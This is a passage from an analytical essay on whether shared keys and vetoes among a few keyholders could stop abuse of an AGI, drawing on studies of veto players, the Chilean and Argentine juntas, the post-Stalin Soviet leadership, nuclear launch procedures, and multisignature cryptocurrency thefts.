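If vetoes slow the start and the end of abuse equally, they make no difference in the long run, because abuse begins half as often but lasts twice as long. They help a country that starts without abuse, at least for the first decade, and harm one where abuse has already begun. A lasting improvement requires vetoes that make abuse harder to start without making it harder to stop. A rule that required every keyholder's approval to begin a use of the AGI, but let any one keyholder end it, would do this.

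The sizes of the two effects are uncertain, because the evidence that vetoes prolong abuse comes mainly from one study of torture and the evidence that they prevent it is mixed. It would be rash to assume that the effects cancel out exactly, or to be confident about which is larger.

### Dictators whose colleagues can remove them

Dictatorships are a closer comparison for a handful of keyholders than parliaments are. Some dictators depend on a small group that can remove them, while others have escaped all such control. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) studied how this difference affects a dictator's willingness to start military conflicts, from threats and shows of force to full-scale wars, using data from 1946 to 1999.

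Her study is useful because it separates the elite's power over the leader from the elite's preferences. She expected civilian elites to be more sceptical of military force than officers, who are trained to use it. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of dictatorship, which she called machines, juntas, bosses and strongmen.

| Who surrounds the leader | The elite can remove the leader | The elite cannot remove the leader |
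|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Machine: no more belligerent than a democracy | Boss: more belligerent than a machine |
| Officers | Junta: more belligerent than a machine | Strongman: the most belligerent |

Civilian machines were the only dictatorships as peaceful as democracies. Their members had both the power to punish the leader and a reason to object to war. Juntas were less peaceful than machines, although their officers could restrain a leader as effectively as civilians, and those officers were readier to agree with him. Bosses were also less peaceful than machines. They shared the machines' civilian attitudes but had no colleagues who could remove them.

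This comes close to showing that shared preferences can make a check ineffective. But it does not compare larger elites with smaller ones, so it doesn't show how peaceful a junta of fifteen would be compared with a junta of three. It also can't easily separate the effect of sole rule from the character of sole rulers. Weeks herself argues that personal dictatorships tend to select leaders whose traits make them more likely to use force, and a man who has defeated all his colleagues may well have been unusually aggressive before he ruled alone.

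Results based on conflicts between pairs of countries look more certain than they are when each pair is treated as separate evidence, because one war can involve many pairs. Earlier research found that personal dictatorships were especially likely to attack democracies. When political scientists re-estimated this effect with a method that allows for links between pairs, it remained but shrank considerably. Findings about the cause also differ somewhat. Several studies find that military dictatorships are more belligerent than civilian ones, while others mainly attribute belligerence to personal rule by a leader with very few supporters.

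Weeks's elites also act after the fact. They can't necessarily stop a leader from starting a war, but he knows they may remove him if it goes badly. Elites might be unable to remove a leader who had used an AGI to seize sole control, so keyholders would have to stop him beforehand, as a real veto does.

Evidence about war also overstates how much insiders will restrain a leader in general. Defeat can remove an entire ruling group from power, so its members have selfish reasons to avoid a reckless war. Surveillance of the opposition usually does them no harm and may help them stay in office. Research on military rule suggests that this difference matters. Military strongmen start more international wars than juntas do, perhaps because they have more reason to fear exile, prison or assassination after losing power. Yet both strongmen and juntas are more likely than civilian dictatorships to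 commit human rights abuses and to become involved in civil wars. Fellow officers apparently restrain a leader from wars that endanger them, but they don't make him treat the population even as well as a civilian dictatorship would.

### Why the comparisons don't settle the matter

Countries may choose their constitutions for reasons that also affect how they treat people. A deeply divided society might insist on many vetoes because its groups fear one another. If repression were then common there, the vetoes could look harmful even if they had prevented something worse. Vetoes could also look more protective than they are, since a peaceful and prosperous country can tolerate institutions that often block the government.

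Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, as Angelova and colleagues did. This comparison excludes the effects of permanent features, such as the electoral system or a powerful second chamber. But it also provides little information about constitutional vetoes, which rarely change, so the study's main results cover only vetoes held by parties in government. Even the formal vetoes of other institutions are hard to count, because many apply only under certain conditions. In November 2002, for example, Germany's upper house rejected two bills from a package of labour reforms, but the lower house could pass one of them anyway by voting again.

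A subtler kind of selection occurs among the vetoes that survive. In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied 21 advanced democracies between 1955 and 2015 and argued that institutions with the same formal veto power differ systematically in how much they restrict lawmaking and the formation of governments. They also asked when such an institution can be influential without coming under heavy pressure to reform. If governments tend to weaken the vetoes that obstruct them most, the ones that remain in the data will obstruct governments unusually little. Keyholders who often refused a powerful president could expect similar pressure.

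Many veto players can also lose their positions. Research on prime ministers finds that the number and variety of veto players explain only part of the variation in prime ministers' power. One suggested reason is that most veto players in a parliamentary system can be removed. A coalition party can block a bill, but its leader may have to choose between giving way and leaving the government. A keyholder whom the president could dismiss would face much the same choice, even if the cryptography were strong.

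The veto players in most of these studies are parties and legislatures, which face elections and need thousands of people to do their work. An objector inside a party can leak a document or resign publicly, and voters can punish the leadership. Three officials with keys to an AGI could meet in private and might need nobody else to carry out their decision. The evidence from democracies may therefore overstate how much the same number of vetoes would restrain such a small group.

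## Juntas and collective leaderships: who was protected from whom

Some governments have been as small and private as a council of AGI keyholders might be. Four commanders ruled Chile from 1973, three ruled Argentina from 1976, and about a dozen party leaders ran the Soviet Union after Stalin's death in 1953. The members of each group knew that one of them might take over, and they worked much harder to prevent that than to protect the people they governed.

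### Chile: a veto for each commander

The heads of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police overthrew the elected government of Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. Most scholars came to believe that the other three soon did little more than approve the decisions of the army's commander, Augusto Pinochet. Robert Barros shared this view when he began the research for *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, but abandoned it while working in the archives. His richest source was a set of verbatim minutes of the junta's secret meetings, lent to him by a retired officer.

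The rules that Barros reconstructed date mainly from June 1974. Pinochet became head of the executive, while all four commanders kept the power to make laws and amend the constitution and had to use it unanimously, a 4-of-4 rule. Gustavo Cuevas (1974), in *El Estatuto Jurídico de la Junta de Gobierno*, called the rule draconian, although he was a legal adviser to the junta and approved of it. He also set out how far the other commanders could interfere in Pinochet's work as president.

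| What Pinochet needed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nobody's consent | Issuing regulations, conducting foreign policy |
| To hear the others, whose advice did not bind him | Appointing judges, granting pardons, deploying the armed forces |
| The others' agreement | Appointing ministers, governors and ambassadors, declaring a state of siege over internal unrest |

So the commanders could keep a man out of the cabinet, but they could only offer an opinion on where Pinochet sent the troops.

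J. Samuel Valenzuela (1997), in *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile*, defends the older view that Pinochet held extraordinary personal power. The presidency of the junta was supposed to rotate every year, but Pinochet kept it, and in December 1974 he took the title of President of the Republic. Because he kept his seat in the junta, he could veto any law meant to limit his power. The point is fair, because the unanimity rule that stopped Pinochet from legislating alone also stopped his colleagues from taking back anything they had given him.

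The vetoes were also less secure than they looked. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* (1985) lists death, resignation or some other permanent disability as the only ways a member could lose his place. In January 1978 the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, opposed a plebiscite Pinochet had called to demonstrate public support. That July the other three members declared Leigh unable to continue. The Commission describes this as a resignation, whereas Valenzuela says Pinochet removed him by a questionable use of the legal texts. Pinochet could not have outvoted Leigh on a law, but with the other two members' support he could take away Leigh's veto by removing him, much as the bargaining models would predict.

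However, he could not give the key to one of his own soldiers. The new commander, Fernando Matthei, was an air force general who had the air force's support, and he became very important ten years later.

### What all four approved

The commanders used their unanimous votes to close Congress, dissolve the Constitutional Court, annul the electoral rolls and ban the parties of the left and, in 1977, all the others. They created a secret police force, the DINA. They declared a state of siege and decreed that it counted as a state of war. In December 1974 they decided that any of their earlier decrees that contradicted the constitution had thereby amended it.

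Montes and Vial (2005), in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile*, cite a truth commission's finding that the military killed close to 3,000 people, including close to 1,000 who disappeared. The courts could in theory have protected prisoners through a writ similar to habeas corpus, but they did not. Barros, who makes the strongest case that the junta limited Pinochet, also states clearly that no institution could restrain the junta when its members agreed.

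The junta's members mostly did agree on how to treat the left. They had carried out the coup together, and they quarreled over which of them should hold power. Ana and Ben in the spatial example were also rivals for control, and this did not stop them from raising private use. Leigh was Pinochet's most determined opponent inside the junta, but his own service was the core of the Joint Command, a secret unit that abducted and killed communists in 1975 and 1976.

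The minutes record debates about laws, so they are a poor guide to who ordered particular killings. In practice the DINA answered to Pinochet, and the other commanders may not have known everything it did. Once they had approved the organisation, it didn't need their consent for each arrest.

### The constitution and the night of the plebiscite

In 1976 the junta issued some partial constitutional acts, hoping to placate foreign critics without giving up power. As Barros explains in *Constitutionalization without Transition* (2002), this set off a sharp argument among the rulers about how long military rule should last. Pinochet tried to hold both executive and legislative power himself, and the navy and air force commanders stopped him. The compromise was the 1980 constitution, which gave Pinochet eight more years as president and left the junta's structure almost unchanged. On Barros's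 reading, Pinochet's colleagues had wanted to keep the junta as it was, though outsiders understandably took the outcome as a victory for him.

Pinochet did gain some power. He gave up his seat in the junta to another army general, whom he could replace at any time. He could also declare a danger to internal peace without any other commander's approval. For renewable periods of six months, this let him arrest people, banish them to remote places or expel them from the country. The public ratified the constitution with 67% of the vote in a plebiscite with no electoral rolls, in which officials counted blank ballots as votes in favour.

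Even so, the constitution came to limit the people who wrote it. From 1981 the junta could no longer amend it without a plebiscite, and a new constitutional court had to review the laws that filled in its details. On 24 September 1985 the court ruled on one of these, a bill on the electoral tribunal, and insisted that the tribunal be at work in time for the plebiscite due in 1988. Cruz-Coke Ossa discusses the ruling in *La sentencia del Tribunal Constitucional de 24 de septiembre de 1985*. In April 1988 the court also told the president and the junta to guarantee equal campaign advertising.

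This second plebiscite would be a yes-or-no vote on a single candidate for the next eight-year term. Pinochet had originally wanted to serve that term without a vote. According to Country Studies' *Imposition of Authoritarian Rule*, his advisers talked him out of it because so long a mandate might have led voters to reject the constitution in 1980. So his colleagues' vetoes may not explain why there was a plebiscite.

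The four commanders, including Pinochet, had to choose the candidate unanimously. If they failed, a National Security Council would decide by simple majority. According to the Inter-American Commission, the council would have had eight members, and the navy, air force and police commanders would have held three of the votes. Their vetoes were therefore weak, because a refusal would have sent the decision to a body that could outvote them. In August 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported the Catholic Church's plea for a consensus candidate in place of Pinochet. The navy's commander, José Toribio Merino, replied that it was too late, and the commanders named Pinochet later that month.

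Pinochet lost the plebiscite on 5 October, with 43% for Yes and 54.7% for No. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, an informant's account that analysts had not fully evaluated, describes what happened next. The government had cut the junta's members off from the official results, so they followed the opposition's count. To narrow Pinochet's options, Matthei told reporters on his way into the palace that No appeared to have won. Pinochet was furious. He had a document ready for the members to sign that would give him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of using those powers to have the armed forces seize the capital.

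Matthei refused Pinochet's request twice. The police commander also refused, as did Humberto Gordon, the army's representative. Gordon's refusal is surprising because he was the member Pinochet could have replaced at will. The spatial model would treat his vote as a copy of Pinochet's, which it probably was most of the time.

The unanimity rule does not deserve all the credit. Kornbluh (2013), in *Oscars*, describes how Washington warned the junta, the army and Pinochet himself, and asked the British government to add its own pressure. More than 7.5 million Chileans had registered to vote, and the opposition's parallel count made fraud hard to hide. According to a CIA informant, Pinochet's plan also depended on street clashes that would justify calling in the army, and the police had already refused an order to lift the cordon that kept demonstrators out. By one in the morning Pinochet was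 asking his colleagues to join a plan that was failing. But he had brought a document for them to sign, which suggests he thought he needed their approval. They also commanded the air force and the police, so he could not easily have gone ahead without it.

Pinochet remained president until March 1990, as the constitution prescribed if he lost the plebiscite. Barros notes in *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile* (2002) that on the evening after the vote, Pinochet, back in uniform, said on television that the voters had rejected only a person and that the rest of the timetable still stood.

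### Argentina: three services, each with a free hand

In 1966 the heads of Argentina's armed services handed power to one general, Juan Carlos Onganía, and four years later they had to overthrow him. Their successors took more care when they seized power in March 1976. A junta of the three service commanders stood above the president and could dismiss him. Nine officers, three from each service, reviewed draft laws. The services also divided ministries, provincial governorships and other posts among themselves, nominally a third each.

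Argentina's junta prevented one-man rule quite effectively. General Jorge Videla stepped down as president on schedule in 1981, the junta dismissed his successor within nine months, and the next president, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost office within days of surrendering the Falkland Islands in June 1982.

Members also used their power to obstruct the president when he was the more cautious party. In December 1978 Videla was ready to accept the pope's mediation in a border dispute with Chile, but the junta made him withdraw his agreement. Argentine forces were about to attack when a new offer from the Vatican ended the crisis. Members also traded favours. The navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, is widely believed to have supported Galtieri for the presidency in return for a plan to take the Falklands, which would be a clear example of a side payment between keyholders.

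Repression did not depend on joint approval. The army split the country into zones, and the generals in charge of them ran their own secret prisons with little interference. The navy had its own prison at its Mechanics School in Buenos Aires, where it held about 5,000 people, few of whom survived. The air force had an area west of the capital. Before an abduction, a unit often arranged for the local police and military to keep away. Whoever controlled the area could in principle have refused, so this was a kind of second approval, but it served mainly to stop the kidnappers and the police from shooting at one another.

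In 1985 prosecutors argued before a civilian court that the juntas had acted as a body, but the judges held each commander responsible for what his own service had done. Videla of the army and Emilio Massera of the navy were sentenced to life, while Orlando Agosti of the air force, who had sat in the same junta, received four and a half years. Acuña notes that after the army later acknowledged its part in state terrorism, the navy and the air force did so in separate documents, which varied in clarity.

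Argentina's armed services divided the power to kill among themselves, and none could veto another's use of it. In AGI terms, this is closer to several parties each owning a system than to several parties sharing the keys to one. Separate ownership gives outsiders no protection if every owner regards the same people as enemies. Argentina's arrangement also failed to protect some insiders. Elena Holmberg, a diplomat loyal to the regime, was abducted and murdered in December 1978, and most accounts blame the navy's unit, whose secret dealings in Paris she had learned about.

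The junta broke up over the Falklands defeat. The navy and air force withdrew, and the army chose the last military president alone. In September 1983, in one of their final agreements, the officers granted themselves an amnesty, which the new Congress annulled that December.

### The Soviet leaders after Stalin

The Soviet leaders had no vetoes, because their top body, the Politburo (called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966), could decide by majority. A majority could therefore remove any member, and all of them remembered that Stalin had ordered colleagues shot. On paper, the Politburo answered to the Central Committee, which had more than a hundred senior officials.

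In the spring of 1953 the other Soviet leaders feared Lavrentiy Beria most, because he ran the secret police and the troops guarding the Kremlin. Nikita Khrushchev and Georgy Malenkov sounded out the others one by one about removing him. On 26 June they denounced him at a Presidium meeting, and army officers they had smuggled past his guards, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov, came in and arrested him. A secret court sentenced him to death that December. The plot worked because Beria controlled the guards but not the army. If machines that obeyed Beria had been watching every door, the officers might never have reached the room.

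Four years later, in June 1957, the Presidium voted seven to four against Khrushchev, who as First Secretary headed the party's staff. Khrushchev replied that only the Central Committee could dismiss a First Secretary, and Zhukov, now defence minister, used military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow. Many of them were regional party secretaries who owed their jobs to Khrushchev. They backed him, and his leading opponents lost their seats. Within a year he had also dismissed Zhukov and made himself prime minister.

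The seven had a majority in the Presidium but lost in the Central Committee, which Khrushchev had been filling with his appointees for years. But appointees stay loyal only while the leader treats them well. In 1961 Khrushchev introduced compulsory turnover on party committees, and in 1962 he split most regional party organisations in two, which sharply reduced many secretaries' power. In October 1964 Leonid Brezhnev and other colleagues called him back from holiday and removed him. They had the support of the head of the KGB and, unlike the seven, had canvassed the Central Committee first.

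Khrushchev's successors agreed that nobody should again be both party leader and prime minister. Brezhnev promised officials security in their posts, mostly sought consensus, and replaced his colleagues slowly enough that they never combined against him. He remained in office until he died in 1982. In his later years, the Politburo became easier to bypass. In December 1979, a handful of members around Brezhnev decided to send troops into Afghanistan, and others added their signatures afterwards.

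Ordinary people in the Soviet Union became much safer after Stalin died in 1953, while those in Chile and Argentina did not as long as the original juntas were in charge. Soviet camps and prison colonies held about two and a half million people when Stalin died and fewer than a million by 1956. Vetoes can't explain this, since none of the Soviet leaders had one, and Beria himself had proposed the first large amnesty. The leaders wanted to dismantle a system of terror that had killed people in their own circle, and police who could no longer arrest ministers on a whim were also less dangerous to ordinary people.

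The Soviet leaders protected only themselves where they could. They crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, and in 1962 soldiers killed more than twenty people during a strike in Novocherkassk. The leadership later sent dissidents to camps and psychiatric hospitals. This suggests that, in a system with several AGI keyholders, outsiders gain most from safeguards that keyholders cannot reserve for themselves. Removing an AGI's ability to track people would protect a journalist as well as a minister, whereas a rule against tracking keyholders would protect only the keyholders.

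### Who chose the keyholders

| Group | Rule for joint decisions | Could the leader replace colleagues? | Could colleagues remove the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | All four, for laws | Only the army's member, from 1981; Leigh's removal took allies | They never tried |
| Argentina | Junta above the president, but each service ran its own repression | No, each service chose its own commander | Yes, in 1981 |
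| Soviet Union under Khrushchev | Majority, with the Central Committee above it | Increasingly, through party appointments | Not in 1957, but in 1964 |
| Soviet Union under Brezhnev | Usually consensus | Slowly | They never tried |

The number of members explains little here. The Soviet group was the largest, yet its leader overcame a majority of it, while Chile's four-member junta kept its collective structure for more than sixteen years. It mattered more whether members had a base that the leader couldn't fill with his own people. Chile's navy and air force promoted their own officers, and each commander needed his service's respect. Soviet leaders held their posts through the party, so whoever appointed party officials gradually chose the people who would decide whether he kept his own post.

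Cohesion within each service also mattered. Chile's commanders could generally count on their services to obey them, so a refusal by Matthei carried weight. The Argentine army's zone commanders were so independent that it is doubtful Videla could have ended the killings just by withdrawing his approval. A keyholder meant to represent an agency should be able to control what that agency does with the AGI.

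Distance between the members helped them much more than it helped outsiders. The death tolls in Argentina and Chile can't settle whether the mutual veto restrained the killing, because the Argentine figure is disputed and the two countries faced armed groups of very different strength. Argentina's official commission documented nearly 9,000 disappearances in a population about two and a half times the size of Chile's, which is roughly the same rate as Chile's 3,000 deaths and would suggest that the veto made no difference. Human-rights groups put the Argentine figure at 30,000, and if they are closer to the truth, Chile's shared rule may have restrained the killing somewhat.

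### Foreign pressure, the economy and public opposition

Each of these regimes changed for reasons unrelated to how its members voted. Montes and Vial argue that Chile's rulers wanted a constitution partly to gain legitimacy in a very legalistic country, and partly to answer foreign anger at crimes such as the 1976 murder of the former foreign minister Orlando Letelier in Washington. A single ruler could have had the same motives. The regime survived a deep recession in 1982 and the mass protests it brought the following year, so economic trouble alone was not enough to end it. Argentina's regime faced military defeat as well as a banking crisis and high inflation. Khrushchev fell after a bad harvest and the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis, and his colleagues had also grown tired of his temper and constant reorganisations.

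Three cases are too few to show how much each cause contributed. They are also unusual, because a history of leaders who could block one another leaves out the juntas in which one officer won so quickly that nobody wrote down a rule. Such a history therefore makes shared rule look more durable than it usually is.

Peru is a reason not to make the opposite mistake of blaming shared rule for the repression. Cuevas contrasted Chile with Peru's military government, where the army's commander was president and the heads of the navy and air force were ministers clearly subordinate to him. Peru's leader faced weaker formal checks than Pinochet, but he was a left-leaning general who had taken power to redistribute land, and his government killed far fewer of its opponents.

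## Nuclear launch rules and shared digital keys

Chile's junta had a unanimity rule, but three commanders removed the fourth by declaring him unable to continue. Nuclear weapons and digital vaults enforce shared approval with locks and codes, which leave less room for such manoeuvres. Armed forces have used these systems for more than sixty years, and companies have trusted them with billions of dollars while skilled thieves tried to break in. They protect well against a rogue officer or a thief with one stolen key, but much less well against the person who gives the orders or someone who controls what the keyholders see.

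### Many hands, one decision

Launching an American nuclear missile takes at least two people acting together. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon or its controls. Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from arming without the right code.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that the president alone can order a nuclear strike, even if every adviser objects. He proves his identity with a code on a plastic card, known as the biscuit. A command centre then turns his order into a message of about 150 characters, which includes the codes that unlock the missiles. The launch crews compare the message with codes from their own safes to check that it is genuine, but nobody asks them whether the strike is a good idea.

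Land-based missiles have a voting system. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and a crew votes to launch when both officers turn their keys together. A launch needs two of the five votes. Knight-Boyle points out that it could go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. Four refusals would stop it if each came from a different crew. But the system is designed to overcome refusals, because it exists to get a valid order through when some crews are dead or cut off.

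In the terms used for AGI, the president is the only keyholder. His key protects people from the armed forces, and President Truman took control of the decision to use the bomb after World War II partly to stop a trigger-happy general from using it. For decades this protection depended on submarine crews obeying orders, because crews that had lost contact with their commanders could physically launch their missiles until the Pentagon finished fitting coded locks in 1997.

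A reckless president still faces some check, because he needs other people to pass on the order. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked questions before going further if an order had come without any crisis to explain it. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service describes the duty of senior commanders as giving advice and then transmitting and implementing whatever the president decides. The crews in the bunkers know almost nothing about why an order was given, so they can't judge whether it is legal. A few senior officers are therefore best placed to object, and an AI system that relayed orders automatically would remove them from the process.

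### Adding a second approver

Officials have twice tried to improvise a second key. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried by President Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state. Around the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, similarly asked officers to call him about any launch order. But neither man had the legal power to stop an order, and lower-ranking officers would not have had to obey him.

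Some proposals would make the second approval formal. One bill would require Congress to approve any first use of nuclear weapons. Another would require the defence secretary to certify that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would also require the attorney general's certification, except when the country is already under attack. Knight-Boyle objects that an official appointed by the president is unlikely to restrain him. In the spatial model this is absorption, because the president would usually choose someone who agreed with him. She also notes that the second approver might be dead or out of reach during an attack, when the president could have less than ten minutes to decide.

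America's allies have also wanted a say in nuclear launches. In 1952 the United States agreed that using its British bases in an emergency would be a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", a qualification that left the president free to act alone. A 1958 agreement set out how the two governments would consult, with a similar escape clause. The Thor missiles that the United States stationed in Britain from 1959 required a British officer and an American officer each to turn a key, so neither government could launch one without the other. A state that wanted a real veto over a shared AGI would need something like the Thor arrangement, since a promise of consultation is easiest to ignore in a crisis.

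### Pakistan's committee

Pakistan's formal rule is closer to a council of keyholders. Its National Command Authority includes the prime minister, senior ministers and the heads of the armed services. According to Military Wiki's *National Command Authority (Pakistan)*, the members decide by consensus, and if they can't agree, each has one vote. That would make it a majority rule in which no member is a veto player.

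The army has more influence than one vote would give it. The Strategic Plans Division, a military body, serves as the authority's secretariat. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), nuclear matters are the division's exclusive domain, and it manages them on the prime minister's behalf. Its officers can therefore shape what the civilian members know and which options they consider.

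The list of members is also easy to change. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, who had a seat on the authority, and made the army chief, Asim Munir, head of all the armed forces. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) records that the cabinet approved the bill on 8 November and the president signed it on the 13th. The National Assembly did not amend the law on the nuclear authority until 20 August 2026, in a vote the opposition boycotted, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act 2010* (2026). The news site Nukta reports that the changes apply retrospectively from 27 November 2025.

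Commentators disagree about what this did to nuclear decisions. The Indian outlet The Wire claims that the use of nuclear weapons now depends entirely on Munir's personal judgement. Asia Times published a reply arguing that the prime minister still chairs the authority and that the fundamentals have not changed. The Wire's claim seems to go too far, because the reform abolished only one seat on the committee. Another defence of the reform, in the Pakistani newspaper The News, argues that the army was already dominant and that the chairman had never been much of a counterweight. If so, Pakistan lost little protection in 2025, because one of its formal approvals was already a weak check.

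### The third officer on B-59

The most famous story about a nuclear veto comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In what National Geographic (2016) describes as the usual version, the captain could fire the torpedo only if all three senior officers on board agreed. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire, a second officer supported him, and the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

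This would be a perfect example of a 3-of-3 rule preventing a catastrophe, but the people who were there tell a less tidy story.

| Source | Where he was | His account |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, head of radio interception | On B-59 | While still submerged, Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready, then consulted two officers and decided to surface |
| Vasili Arkhipov, brigade chief of staff | On B-59's bridge | After surfacing, Savitsky was blinded and shocked by an American aircraft, and could have dived and assumed that war had begun |
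| Ryurik Ketov, captain | On another submarine | After surfacing, Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, and Arkhipov called him back |
| Anatoly Leonenko, torpedo officer | Inside B-59 | Savitsky gave the order both before and after surfacing, and Arkhipov stopped him the second time |

The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* does not mention a vote or a three-officer rule. Orlov says only that Savitsky decided after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the commanders of the other submarines doubt even that Savitsky gave the order. Arkhipov spoke at a conference in 1997 but avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo and left out his own part, according to the National Security Archive (2022), which also notes that none of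 the other men in the table saw what happened between him and Savitsky on the bridge.

The evidence about the rule also conflicts. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive says that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. But the captains reportedly received spoken instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine, and the National Security Archive's (2012) description of those instructions doesn't mention anyone else's consent. On a sister submarine, B-130, the officer guarding the torpedo told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. These rules could all have existed together, with one for arming the torpedo and another for firing it. But nobody has published a written version, and the Russian documents on the mission are still secret.

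The accounts of what happened on the surface agree that Savitsky had started down the ladder believing he was under attack, that the signals officer caused a brief delay by getting stuck in the hatch with his searchlight, and that Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw the Americans signalling and told Savitsky. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's version, Arkhipov cancelled the order as Savitsky's superior, so his rank may have mattered more than any right to refuse.

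On this evidence, Arkhipov helped because he knew something that Savitsky didn't and had the standing to make him listen. Two more officers inside the hull, hearing the same explosions and shouted order, might well have agreed with their captain. The delay at the hatch also gave Arkhipov time to speak.

### How several people share a digital key

A digital signature is a number that only someone with a secret key can produce, and that anyone can check. The simplest way to share control is to give each person a separate key and have a program count the signatures. A threshold signature instead divides one key among all of them. For a 2-of-3 rule, the key is the height at zero of an otherwise random straight line, and each keyholder receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so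 one keyholder alone learns nothing about the key. (A 3-of-n rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.) To sign, each keyholder uses their point to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid one. The keyholders never pool the points themselves, because whoever did so would have the whole key.

The same methods could control computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes multiparty control among its options for preventing risky AI training runs. Some proposals would go further and split an AGI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, among several states. The mathematics guarantees that too few shares won't work, but not that the keyholders are independent or know what they are signing.

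### Three thefts

In March 2022, thieves took more than $600 million from Ronin, a service that moved cryptocurrency in and out of the online game Axie Infinity. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine keys. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, held four. During a busy period in November 2021, the organisation that held another key had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so when the thieves broke into Sky Mavis, they could produce all five signatures. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a customer tried and failed to withdraw money.

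Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight of nine keys. This would have stopped the same theft, but it also let any two refusals block a withdrawal. With four keys, Sky Mavis could now block every withdrawal by itself, whereas before, the other five keyholders could in principle have approved one without it. Raising a threshold without first spreading the keys may turn the largest keyholder into a veto player.

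In February 2025, thieves took nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. Several people with separate keys looked at the request and approved it. The thieves had tampered with the software that displayed the request, so the keyholders saw a routine transfer when they were actually signing over control of the funds.

In a smaller theft on 1 April 2026, thieves took about $280 million from the trading platform Drift (Fortune, 2026). The security firm QuillAudits reports in *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026) that two of Drift's five signatures were enough, and that the thieves had tricked two signers into approving harmful transactions in advance. The technology chief of the wallet maker Ledger, cited in Gill's *$280M Drift Protocol Hack Mirrors $1.5B Bybit Breach* (2026), compared the case to Bybit's because the signers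 had not known what they were authorising. TRM Labs, an investigations firm quoted by The Hacker News (2026), identified a second failure. Drift had recently begun letting its administrators' decisions take effect without a waiting period, which removed the last chance for somebody to notice. According to QuillAudits, the thieves emptied the vaults in under twelve minutes.

| Theft | Approvals required | What gave the thieves enough of them |
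|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | Control of one company's systems |
| Bybit, 2025 | Several signers | Control of one display |
| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 | Deceiving two signers |

The cryptography worked in every case. The thieves were outsiders, but someone inside an AGI council could exploit the same weaknesses with less effort. A member whose staff wrote the summaries for everyone else would not need to break into anything. In Drift's case, approvals also remained valid long after the signers gave them. A president could similarly save up approvals and use them all on one day. An approval should therefore name a specific use and expire soon, and a major change should take effect only after a delay.

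### Counting keys that can fail separately

Ronin's nine keys gave far less protection than nine independent keys would have. Keyholders can also fail together if they have the same employer, because one manager can put pressure on all of them, or if they rely on the same information.

This problem differs from absorption, which concerns what keyholders want. Suppose a judge and a general have opposite views on surveillance, and the judge would refuse any increase. If both receive a summary that describes a new tracking programme as routine maintenance, both may sign. In the spatial model, the judge's veto would have stopped the programme, but the model assumes that the judge knows where the proposal lies.

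Multiple approvers can offer much less protection when they rely on a shared source. Suppose three approvers must all agree, and each wrongly approves 20% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of bad requests. Now suppose that half the time all three follow the same briefing, and that following it leads them to approve 20% of bad requests. The group then approves 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4% of them, thirteen times as many.

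The effective number of keys is the number of fully independent approvers who would do equally well. If one approver lets through a share p of bad requests and the whole group lets through a share F, the effective number is ln F ÷ ln p. For these three approvers, it is ln 0.104 ÷ ln 0.2, or about 1.4. In this case, giving the three separate information helps much more than tripling their number. Adding six people who read the same briefing would only reduce the share of bad requests approved from 10.4% to 10.0%. If the original three relied on the briefing only one time in ten, they would approve 2.7%, and their effective number would rise to 2.2.

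Someone who can keep trying benefits even more from the shared briefing. With independent approvers, ten bad requests have about an 8% chance of getting at least one through. With the briefing, the chance is about 67%. These figures assume that each request's outcome is independent of the others and that nobody becomes suspicious after the first few, so a careful council should do better. A clever attacker would raise the odds by choosing requests that were likely to fool everyone.

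### Good requests that fail

Requiring more keys also blocks more good requests. If each of nine keyholders independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good request or being unavailable, requiring all nine to approve would block 37% of good requests (1 − 0.95⁹). Requiring any seven to approve would block about 0.8%.

| Rule | Bad requests approved, independent mistakes | Bad requests approved, shared briefing half the time | Good requests blocked, independent refusals |
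|---|---|---|---|
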